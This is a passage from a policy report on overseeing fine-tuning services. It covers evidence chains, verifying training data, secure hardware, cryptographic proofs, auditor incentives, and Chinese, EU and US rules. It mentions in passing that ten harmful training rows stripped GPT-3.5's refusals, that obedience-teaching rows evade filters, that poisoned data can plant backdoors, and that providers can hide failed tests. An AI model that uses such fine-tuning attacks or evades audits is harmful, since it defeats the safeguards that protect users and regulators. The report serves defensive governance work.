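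Tanker owners nevertheless obeyed the equipment rules far better than the discharge limits. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, draw on Mitchell's research to report that discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit between 1954 and 1978, while compliance with the equipment rules was "almost perfect". A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. Owners had strong financial reasons to break both kinds of rule, which applied to the same countries over the same period. Mitchell, in *Regime Design Matters* (1994), therefore attributes the difference to the design of the rules. The equipment was easy to see, the penalties were credible, and the tanks prevented violations instead of deterring them.

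Model testing may leave a regulator better evidence than data screening, because the tuned model still exists afterward, at least for as long as the provider keeps it. A data screen is over in minutes and leaves only what the provider chooses to record. Data screening is a rule about means, as is requiring a ship to have a ballast tank, but inspectors can check for the tank because it stays on the ship.

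### The chain of evidence

A provider's records are useful only if an inspector can tell that five things belong together: the dataset the customer submitted, the dataset used in training, the trained model, the model tested and the model served. The simplest tool for this is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, which a standard program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character fingerprint for a file of any size. Changing one comma in the training data gives a completely different fingerprint, and the method is designed so that nobody can construct another file with the same one.

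| Link | What could differ | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted dataset to dataset used | The provider drops rows, adds its own, or trains on a file it never screened | Fingerprints of the file at upload, at screening and at the start of training |
| Dataset used to trained model | The provider uses other settings, another base model or extra training | Settings, random seed and checkpoints, so that an inspector can repeat part of the training |
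| Trained model to model tested | The provider tests another checkpoint, or adds a filter for the test | Fingerprint of the tested weights and a list of all filters and settings |
| Model tested to model served | The provider serves a later or compressed version | Fingerprint of the weights in use, signed by the hardware that runs them |

Some of these differences are harmless. For example, a provider may drop the rows its screen flagged, as long as it records which ones. Others save the provider money but harm the customer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) warns that a service may skip part of a customer's data, or serve a smaller or more heavily compressed model than it advertises.

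In reinforcement fine-tuning, the record must also include a fingerprint of the grader, because the same prompts can produce very different models depending on the grader. If a customer tunes an already tuned model, the chain of records has to go back to the first tuning job.

A provider can hide failed tests even when the chain is complete. As calculated earlier, a model with a true failure rate of 6% has a 23% chance of passing a test of 330 prompts with a 5% limit. A provider that ran five independent tests on this model and reported only the best would pass 73% of the time.

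A signed log makes it harder for a provider to hide a failed test after recording it. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. Every day, the provider signs the latest entry and sends its fingerprint to the regulator. If the provider later deletes a failed test, the fingerprints of all later entries change and no longer match the regulator's copies. But the regulator cannot use the log to detect a test that the provider never entered.

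### Repeating a check

To repeat a data check, an inspector needs the training file and the version of the screen that the provider used. A program that grades rows should then give the same result. An AI reader may give a different result each time, so the provider should also keep the AI's original report.

Storing the files is fairly easy. At Microsoft's limit of 512 MB per file, 10,000 files would take up at most about 5 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Privacy is a stronger objection, because a collection of customers' medical, legal and financial files would be a valuable target for thieves.

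A regulator should probably require the provider to keep an encrypted copy of each training file for a fixed period, perhaps a year. If the provider kept only the fingerprints, an inspector who selected a job would have to get the file from the customer. A matching fingerprint would show that it was the file the provider had received. But a customer who had trained a harmful model could claim to have deleted the file, and nobody can reconstruct a dataset from its fingerprint.

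An inspector can repeat a model test only while the model is available. After OpenAI switches off its tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in January 2027, an inspector will be able to test one only if OpenAI has kept the weights and agrees to run them. A repeated test will also give a somewhat different score by chance, so a small gap proves nothing. If the provider keeps the test questions, the model's answers and the grades, an inspector can grade the answers again years later, even if the model is no longer available. That would expose lenient grading but not invented answers.

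Microsoft keeps only a list of verdicts from its evaluations, not the training data or the scores. This protects customers' privacy, but an inspector could do little with the list except count how many models failed. The list would look the same whether Microsoft had tested 1,000 good models or approved 1,000 models without testing any. If a customer still had the training file and the model was still running, the inspector could repeat both checks, but could compare the results only with the verdict. If Microsoft also kept the scores, the number of prompts, and fingerprints of the file and the weights, an inspector could verify much more, and these records would reveal almost nothing about the customer's data.

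A regulator that distrusts the records could also pose as a customer, submit files it knows to be harmful, and see whether the provider stops them. Volunteer computing projects, in which people lend their computers to researchers, have similarly mixed in tasks with known answers. Jin, Zhang and colleagues note in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) that this reduced errors with little overhead. If a provider catches half of harmful jobs, as it claims, the chance that ten would all get through is 0.5^10, about one in 1,000. Ten jobs at $120, the average price in the 2025 audit study, would cost $1,200.

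Planted jobs require no access to other customers' data, and they test both whether the provider ran a check and whether the check works. The regulator would need to keep changing its accounts and files so that the provider couldn't recognize them.

### Proving which data trained a model

A matching fingerprint shows that the provider had a file, but not that it trained the model on that file. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check this. The trainer gives an inspector a transcript containing the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. The inspector repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and compares the result with the recorded one.

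When the inspector repeats a stretch of training, the result never exactly matches the reported checkpoint, because hardware introduces tiny variations. The inspector therefore divides the gap between the two by the distance the weights moved during that stretch. If the weights moved 10 units and the repeat ended 0.2 units from the reported checkpoint, the error is about 2%. A made-up checkpoint would normally be much further off.

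The team also developed a quicker test for the stretches of training that the inspector doesn't repeat. For a short time after training on an example, a model predicts it better than similar text it wasn't trained on. The inspector measures this with the loss, which is lower when the model predicts a text better. If the average loss is 3.0 on text outside the training data and 2.7 on a sample of training rows, the memorization score is the difference, 0.3. The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on those rows. If it doesn't, the trainer may have skipped them.

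Choi and colleagues tried these methods on two older families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. Checking added as little as 1.3% to the computing used for training. The trainer has to commit to a random seed and a data order in advance, because a cheater who can choose them later may be able to construct a false transcript that leads to the same model.

The main weakness for fine-tuning is that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a change to a few rows, and ten rows were enough to undo GPT-3.5's refusals. However, fine-tuning jobs are small enough to repeat in full. Choi and colleagues ruled out full repeats for large training runs because a government would need as much computing power for audits as all the developers combined. Repeating 1% of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs at $120 each would cost only $12,000. A full repeat could reveal even a few extra rows if they changed the weights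 by more than the hardware variation. It would have to run on the provider's servers if the base model's weights were secret.

Jin and colleagues built AFTUNE, a system for such cases. It divides training into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few steps. During training, the provider stores the numbers that pass between blocks and sends their fingerprints to the customer. The customer later chooses some blocks, and a secure processor at the provider repeats those calculations and reports whether the results match the fingerprints. The provider has to commit to the fingerprints before it knows which blocks the customer will choose. A regulator could take the customer's place.

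If the provider has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks ten at random, the chance of catching it is 65%. If the provider has tampered with only one block, the chance is 1%. A customer worried about inserted data should therefore check the block where data enters the model at every step, instead of choosing blocks at random.

This record-keeping slowed the training of two language models by 11% to 36% and used 131 to 304 GB of storage for every 2,048 training examples. Verifying a served model's answers was harder because rounding differences in a common 16-bit number format were large enough to hide tampering. A reliable check needed a more precise format.

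### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an area that the computer's other software can't read or change. The chip takes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a protected key. An inspector who trusts the chip's maker can then confirm which program ran.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses this to connect most of the chain of evidence. A signed record of the fine-tuning contains fingerprints of the dataset and the resulting model. A record of the test contains fingerprints of the model, the test questions and the score. A record of a conversation contains fingerprints of the model and the messages. If the model's fingerprint is the same in all three, the provider tested the model it trained and used that model in the conversation. The inspector can establish this without seeing the training data or the weights.

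The system also produces signed records of a dataset's statistics. A data screen could presumably run the same way and produce a signed record that links the file's fingerprint to the verdict. A regulator could then confirm, without reading the file, that the provider had screened it.

Making the records took up at most 2.3% of fine-tuning time and about 11% of the time for a multiple-choice test. It nearly tripled the time for a single question to Llama-3.1-8B, from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, but took up only 11% of the time in a session of 50 questions. A provider would therefore do better to sign records of long sessions than of every answer.

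Those figures don't include the slowdown from running the hardware in its secure mode. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured this slowdown on Nvidia's B200 chips in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The secure mode reduced the rate at which a model could serve answers by 1% to 3% with well-configured software, but by 30% to 40% with standard software. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so a regulator might want an independent measurement.

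Model size is another constraint. Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters on a single chip. Jin and colleagues consider it impractical to fine-tune much larger models entirely inside secure hardware, so AFTUNE checks only selected blocks.

The biggest weakness is that the provider may own the computers. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system is not designed to withstand physical attacks, such as tapping the connection to a computer's memory. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes running safety tests in secure hardware, also acknowledges that its method depends on the companies that make the hardware. Physical tampering is less of a worry when a provider rents computers from an independent cloud company, but Microsoft, Google and Amazon run fine-tuning services in their own data centers.

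### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data or relying on a chip maker. The provider commits to the dataset and weights by publishing their fingerprints. It then rewrites a training step as a very long list of equations and proves that its hidden numbers satisfy them all.

A common technique called sumcheck lets a provider prove that a huge set of numbers adds up to a claimed total. In each round, the inspector's computer sends a random number, and the provider must give an answer consistent with its earlier ones. Each round halves the remaining problem, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. A provider that started with a false total would almost certainly contradict itself.

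According to Xia and colleagues, an inspector can check a finished proof in milliseconds to seconds. But for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, producing a proof of one fine-tuning step takes about two to four minutes on a data-center chip, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If a customer trains on 1,000 rows three times, eight rows at a step, the job has 375 steps, and proving them all would take about 13 to 26 hours.

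*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports a faster system that needs 17 to 31 seconds per step, or about two to three hours for the same job. Its proof also shows that the training used the committed dataset and respected quotas on the dataset's sources, and an inspector can check the proof in under 0.2 seconds. Both systems work only for methods that train a small set of added weights and leave the base model unchanged.

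A regulator could demand cryptographic proofs for a random sample of jobs. But a proof takes 1,000 times as much computing as training, so proofs for just 1% of jobs would take ten times as much computing as training all of them. For now, secure hardware and repeated training seem more practical. Proofs may be worthwhile for a few high-risk jobs, especially if the regulator doesn't trust the hardware.

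A model's test results can also be proved. Xia and colleagues describe a system that proves how well a fixed model performs on inputs an auditor has chosen, however long the model was trained. Most of the work for one 512-token input took 131 seconds with a 13-billion-parameter model, so 330 inputs would take about 12 hours at that rate. A safety test would also need proofs that the model wrote the answers and that the grader scored them correctly.

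A proof that a provider ran its screen on every file adds little safety if the screen misses most harmful files. Besides such a proof, a regulator needs planted jobs or independent tests to learn what the screen catches.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Outside auditors can do this work, but they may be reluctant to report problems at a company that hires them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting plants to hire auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report it to the regulator. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently skipped some of the measurements.

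The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The team randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which assigned each plant a random auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors with more accurate reports also earned more.

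Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often just below it. Under the new one, they were 80% less likely to do so. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more honestly under the new one. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction.

The changes were introduced together, so Duflo and colleagues could not tell how much each one contributed. The regulator could also close plants or cut off their electricity, so accurate reports had consequences. The same auditing system might achieve less under a regulator that rarely acted on bad results.

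AI companies that have promised the US government that they will hire outside auditors could recreate Gujarat's old system if they choose and pay those auditors themselves. A regulator could instead charge providers a fee per job, assign the auditors and have a second auditor repeat some of the tests. Repeating 20% of the audits on 10,000 jobs would cost $2,000 using the $1 basic audit from the 2025 study, plus the cost of investigating disagreements between auditors.

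A regulator could also reduce the effect of random variation by scoring auditors as the Gujarat team did, averaging the differences between each auditor's readings and the repeat measurements. Two honestly conducted 330-prompt tests of a model with a 4% failure rate will often differ by one or two percentage points. Over 100 such models, the average difference should usually be within about 0.3 points of zero, so an auditor who reported failure rates a full point too low would stand out.

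A regulator can assign auditors at random only if several are qualified. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Probably far fewer firms can test tuned models, and a regulator would have to stop them from selling other services to the providers they audit.

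## What current rules require of tuned models

China sets numerical limits for both the training data and the model's answers. The main European and American rules regulate companies that build large models and do not cover most fine-tuning jobs.

### China's limits on data and answers

Two Chinese national standards from the State Administration for Market Regulation took effect on November 1, 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654, 2025) sets safety requirements for generative AI services. *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (GB/T 45652, 2025) adds detailed rules on training data.

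The service standard, GB/T 45654, applies to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public, through a chat window or a programming interface. It mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. It could cover a chatbot on a bank's website, but apparently not one that only the bank's staff use. Neither standard sets separate duties for a company that tunes a model on a customer's file. A customer that offers the tuned model to the public clearly has to comply. The company that tuned and hosts the model may also have to comply, because it supplies the model through a programming interface.

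| Check | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of data | Random sample of any size | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |
| Fine-tuning data after filtering | 10% of the data or 1,000 items | No known risky content |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 graded by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
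| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The data rules cover 29 types of content, including incitement to subvert the state, ethnic hatred, discrimination, trade secrets and violations of privacy. A source can be a website, a public dataset or a "data provider", so a customer who uploads a file might count as one. A 2024 draft of the data standard included instructions for companies to identify and record risky content, but not the 5% limit.

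These numbers suit the huge datasets used to train base models better than a customer's fine-tuning file. Many of these files have fewer than 4,000 rows, too few for an inspector to draw the required sample. The data standard also requires several sources for each type of data. Read literally, this requirement would rule out tuning a model only on a company's own support conversations.

The 5% limit alone would do little to protect a tuned model. It would allow 50 bad rows in a file of 1,000, and ten were enough to undo GPT-3.5's refusals. The requirement that filtered fine-tuning data contain no known risky content is much stricter. But an inspector who reads only a random tenth of the file could miss ten bad rows that got past the filter. Rows that only teach a model to be obedient contain nothing on the list and would probably satisfy both rules.

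The data standard covers some problems that a filter for harmful text would miss. Companies must check fine-tuning data for factual errors, and they must check data for specialized fields for misleading or invented content. Those checks could catch a file of bad medical advice. The standard recommends but does not require screening for poisoned data, including rows that plant a hidden trigger. The service standard requires regular inspection of the model for such backdoors, but it sets no detection rate, and an assessor only has to find a technical plan and records of the inspections.

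#### The test of the model

For the main test of a model's answers, the service standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 questions on 31 types of risk, with monthly updates. Each of the 17 political and discrimination risks needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others at least 20. The assessors then draw 1,000 questions at random.

A test of this length distinguishes fairly well between models on either side of the pass mark. By the same arithmetic as for shorter tests, a model that gives risky answers 8% of the time has a 99% chance of passing, and one that gives them 12% of the time has a 3% chance. But the pass mark is lenient, since a model can pass with 100 risky answers in 1,000. The pass mark also applies to the total score. A risk with 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 makes up 2.5% of the test, so a model could fail every question about it and still pass comfortably. Fine-tuning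 can easily cause such narrow problems, and OpenAI's separate thresholds for each category are better suited to catching them.

The limit on refusals is a good idea that other regulators could copy. A model cannot pass by refusing everything, because it must also answer at least 95% of a set of legitimate questions on topics including Chinese history, culture, the political system, health, age and gender. A specialized model may skip subjects outside its field if its developer moves questions about them to the set it should refuse. A customer could therefore tune a medical chatbot to decline history questions without failing the test. The 90% pass mark is among the main requirements, but the refusal rates and sample sizes for the model test come from an appendix of reference methods.

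Companies must also have a procedure for repeating the safety assessment after "important" updates. The main requirements do not define "important" or say whether a customer's tuning job counts. If every job counted, the cost could be prohibitive. Grading 1,000 answers by hand at one minute each would take nearly 17 hours and cost about $1,700 at $100 an hour, while the average job in the 2025 audit study cost $120.

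#### How a recommended standard affects registration

The "T" in GB/T marks a standard as recommended rather than mandatory. But the service standard's introduction links it to the filing and registration of AI services, which Chinese law requires for services that can influence public opinion. A company that wants to launch such a service therefore has a strong reason to follow the standard.

The Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, explains two procedures, filing and registration. A provider of a generative AI service with influence on public opinion must complete a safety assessment and file through the provincial internet regulator, which passes the application to the national regulator. A service that directly calls a model already on file only has to register. By November 1, 2025, companies had filed 611 services and registered 306 applications,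 according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025).

The guide's definition of registration does not make clear whether a company that tunes a filed model can register or must make a new filing. The company still relies on the filed model, but the weights it uses are no longer the ones the regulator has on file. If registration is enough, the company could avoid a full assessment of the change. If every tuned model needs a new filing, a cheap tuning job could lead to a long administrative process.

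It is also unclear how strictly officials apply the standards. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the service standard, doubts that the standard's more demanding measures are enforceable while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market. This may not be the company that runs the fine-tuning service. The provider must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

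The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply these duties to a company that modifies someone else's model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification as likely to meet this test if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

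A common estimate of the computing used in training is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the number of arithmetic operations. Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. Training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is one third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. A customer who tunes all the weights on 1,000 rows of 500 tokens, going through the file three times, trains on 1.5 million tokens and uses about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. The threshold is more than 3 million times as high.

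Since N is the same for both, the customer would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. The largest file that Microsoft accepts, 512 MB, holds roughly 128 million tokens of English text, so training on it three times would use only about one 13,000th of the threshold. Reinforcement fine-tuning needs more computing because the model generates many answers to each prompt. But even 1,000 prompts, each with 16 answers of 2,000 tokens, repeated ten times, would use only about one 12,000th of the threshold, including the computing needed to generate the answers.

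If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the Commission substitutes one-third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for any other. In the example, the lower figure would correspond to about 700 billion tokens, far more than an ordinary fine-tuning job uses. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its test and calls the test forward-looking.

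The amount of computing used to tune a model is a poor measure of how much safety it loses, as the $0.20 job that removed GPT-3.5's refusals showed. But *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that computing is not the only criterion. A regulator could argue that removing the refusals of a highly capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little training it took. The guidelines give no example of this, so a customer could not tell from them when a small job would count. Orrick adds that the guidelines do not settle whether several modifications by the same company are counted together. This hardly matters for ordinary jobs, since it would take over 3 million of them to reach the threshold in the example.

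A modifier that becomes a model provider only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties that apply to models with systemic risk and must notify the Commission.

#### Who modifies a hosted model

The Commission decides case by case who has modified a model. A footnote in its guidelines lists control over the weights as an important factor when someone tunes a model through a programming interface. Who made the modification matters because fine-tuning by the original provider is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025).

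| Job | Who controls the tuned weights | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Google tunes Gemini for a customer | Google | If Google counts as the modifier, the tuned model may fall under its existing duties for Gemini |
| Microsoft tunes GPT-4.1 for a bank | Microsoft | No new model provider unless the change is significant |
| A customer tunes an open model and downloads it | The customer | No new model provider unless the change is significant |

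If tuned versions of Gemini fall under Google's existing duties, Google would have to consider them in its risk assessment, but Microsoft could run the same kind of tuning job on OpenAI's model without becoming a model provider. This difference seems hard to justify by the risk to users, and the guidelines do not discuss it.

The EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives model providers one way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Signatories promise safeguards that can withstand attacks, including malicious fine-tuning, and must consider how they release the model. They may do less testing on a model that is similar to one they have already found safe, if quick benchmarks and known differences suggest no greater risk. This could apply to a developer's own tuned versions. But the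 Code does not specifically require providers to screen customers' files or test every tuned model.

A tuned model can also face stricter rules because of its purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that anyone whose modification results in a high-risk AI system may become the provider of that system and take on a provider's duties. A bank that tuned a general-purpose model to assess people's creditworthiness could fall under this rule, however little computing it used. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover both the quality of the training data and testing against measures chosen in advance. They would not normally apply if the bank tuned the model only to answer questions about opening hours. The requirements were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025.

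The Commission gained its main enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, order its withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office explained in a 2026 Q&A document that obligations may shift depending on how much a model is modified and who has operational control. The office expects to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those aren't enough.

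### Disclosure and voluntary promises in the United States

Two California laws that took effect on January 1, 2026 bear on fine-tuning. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI for public use to post a summary of their training data online. The law counts fine-tuning as a substantial modification if the tuning materially changes how a system works or performs. A bank that released a tuned chatbot to Californians might therefore have to describe where the training data came from, roughly how many examples it used, and whether they included personal information or copyrighted work.

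AB 2013 does not require anyone to screen the data or test the model. A company could comply by truthfully describing a dataset that made its model dangerous, and a high-level summary would probably not reveal ten harmful rows. The law covers datasets but does not mention graders, so a developer could describe the prompts used in reinforcement fine-tuning without disclosing what the grader rewarded. If a bank and Microsoft produce a model together, both could fit the definition of a developer, and the law does not assign the duty to one of them.

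SB 53 covers developers that train "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning by the developer. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their approach to catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments. The law's definition of a catastrophe includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Abusive answers or bad financial advice from a tuned chatbot would fall far below that threshold.

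The law does not define "substantially modified" or mention models tuned for customers. The bank would not become a frontier developer by tuning a model, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing. OpenAI could argue that a customer's tuned version is not a new OpenAI release. Many models that customers can tune, such as the small and fairly old Claude 3 Haiku, probably fall below the threshold.

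At the federal level, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

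None of these deadlines is specific to tuned models. An auditor could examine how a company screens fine-tuning data or tests tuned models, but only if the company or the coming standards include those checks. Microsoft and Amazon, which both run large fine-tuning services, are not among the six companies. OpenAI is, but it stops accepting fine-tuning jobs on January 6, less than a week after the deadline for hiring auditors. Of the large services still open to customers, Google's is therefore the most likely to be audited this way.

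### Who should hold the duty

Someone has to be responsible for a tuned model's safety, and several companies may have contributed to the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares regulating the companies that build models, regulating those that modify them, and relying on liability or voluntary guidance.

Placing duties on modifiers would let a regulator act directly against a company that had made a model dangerous, by requiring it to register, test the modified model or restore its safeguards. But there are many modifiers. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which permits modification, grew from over 1,000 organizations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year, although not all of them will have tuned a model. Many modifiers are small and may not know enough about the base model to test it properly. A customer of a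 hosted service may also lack access to the weights, so it could not compare them or monitor the model's activations.

Fewer companies build models than modify them, and the builders usually have more money and expertise. A regulator could require builders to test how fine-tuning affects a model, check customers' identities and cut off customers who tune models on dangerous data. But builders can't predict every modification, and they have little control over a model once they publish its weights. Williams and colleagues also warn that strict duties could lead builders to ban useful modifications or watch customers too closely. A company might even set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the rules forbid its main business from doing.

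Liability law would not require defining dangerous modifications in advance. An injured person could sue a company that had failed to take reasonable care, but might need to prove that fine-tuning, rather than the base model or how someone used the model, caused the harm. The company would have most of the evidence. Contracts can also shift the cost between whoever built the model and whoever modified it. Voluntary guidance is quicker to introduce and could serve as a trial for later rules, but companies could ignore it.

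Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and including the risks of modification in any rules for model builders. They would add duties for modifiers only if these measures were not enough. A modifier would then be regulated if the original model was regulated and the modifier had knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards, or had other reasons to believe that the risk had become unacceptable. The modifier would have to register and show that the model was safe enough or that it had dealt with the risk.

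This proposal suits fine-tuning better than the EU's computing threshold does, because it could cover a very small job that removed a model's refusals. But it often wouldn't cover a company that weakened its model's refusals by accident, because the company wouldn't know it had done so. A test by the fine-tuning service would help. If Microsoft told the bank that the tuned model had become much more willing to help with crimes, the bank could no longer claim that it didn't know this when it used the model.

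The comparison doesn't settle whether hosting companies should have duties of their own, a question Williams and colleagues suggest for further research. Fine-tuning services are the strongest case for such duties. When Google tunes Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, Alibaba takes no part and probably doesn't know about it. The customer may have no safety staff, so Google is the only one of the three that can easily run both checks. Alibaba could still reasonably be expected to publish what it knows about how fine-tuning affects Qwen.

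### The case for focusing on data

Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Data-Centric AI Governance* that policymakers pay too much attention to models and too little to data. They say that terms such as "frontier model" are vague and that a fairly small model can match a much larger one if its data is specific enough. They want policymakers to consider the size and content of datasets when assessing risk.

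The computing thresholds in the EU guidelines and SB 53 would not apply to a small model that a customer has tuned on specialized data, even though it could do more harm in one field than a large general model. Chen and colleagues' forecasting study also gives some support to a focus on data, since the choice of dataset affected misbehavior more than the choice of model did.

But dataset size can mislead a regulator as badly as the amount of computing. Williams and colleagues suggest the amount of fine-tuning data as a possible alternative to a computing threshold, but a limit of, say, 10,000 rows would have exempted the ten-row attack on GPT-3.5. Judging the data's content is more promising but has the same difficulties as data screening, since harmless-looking rows can also weaken refusals. Gupta and colleagues themselves call for careful, quantitative evaluation of what models can do,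 so their argument does not support a rule based only on the data.

The best target for a rule also depends on how fine-tuning makes a model more dangerous. To teach a model new specialized knowledge, such as unpublished details of how to make a pathogen more contagious, a customer normally has to include that knowledge in the training data. An expert or a well-designed screen could detect it there, and a rule could restrict access to the most dangerous datasets before anyone trains on them. Removing refusals doesn't require such data, because the model already has the ability and training only has to stop it from refusing. A regulator worried mainly about new capabilities therefore has good reason to begin with the data, while one worried about lost safeguards has to test the model.
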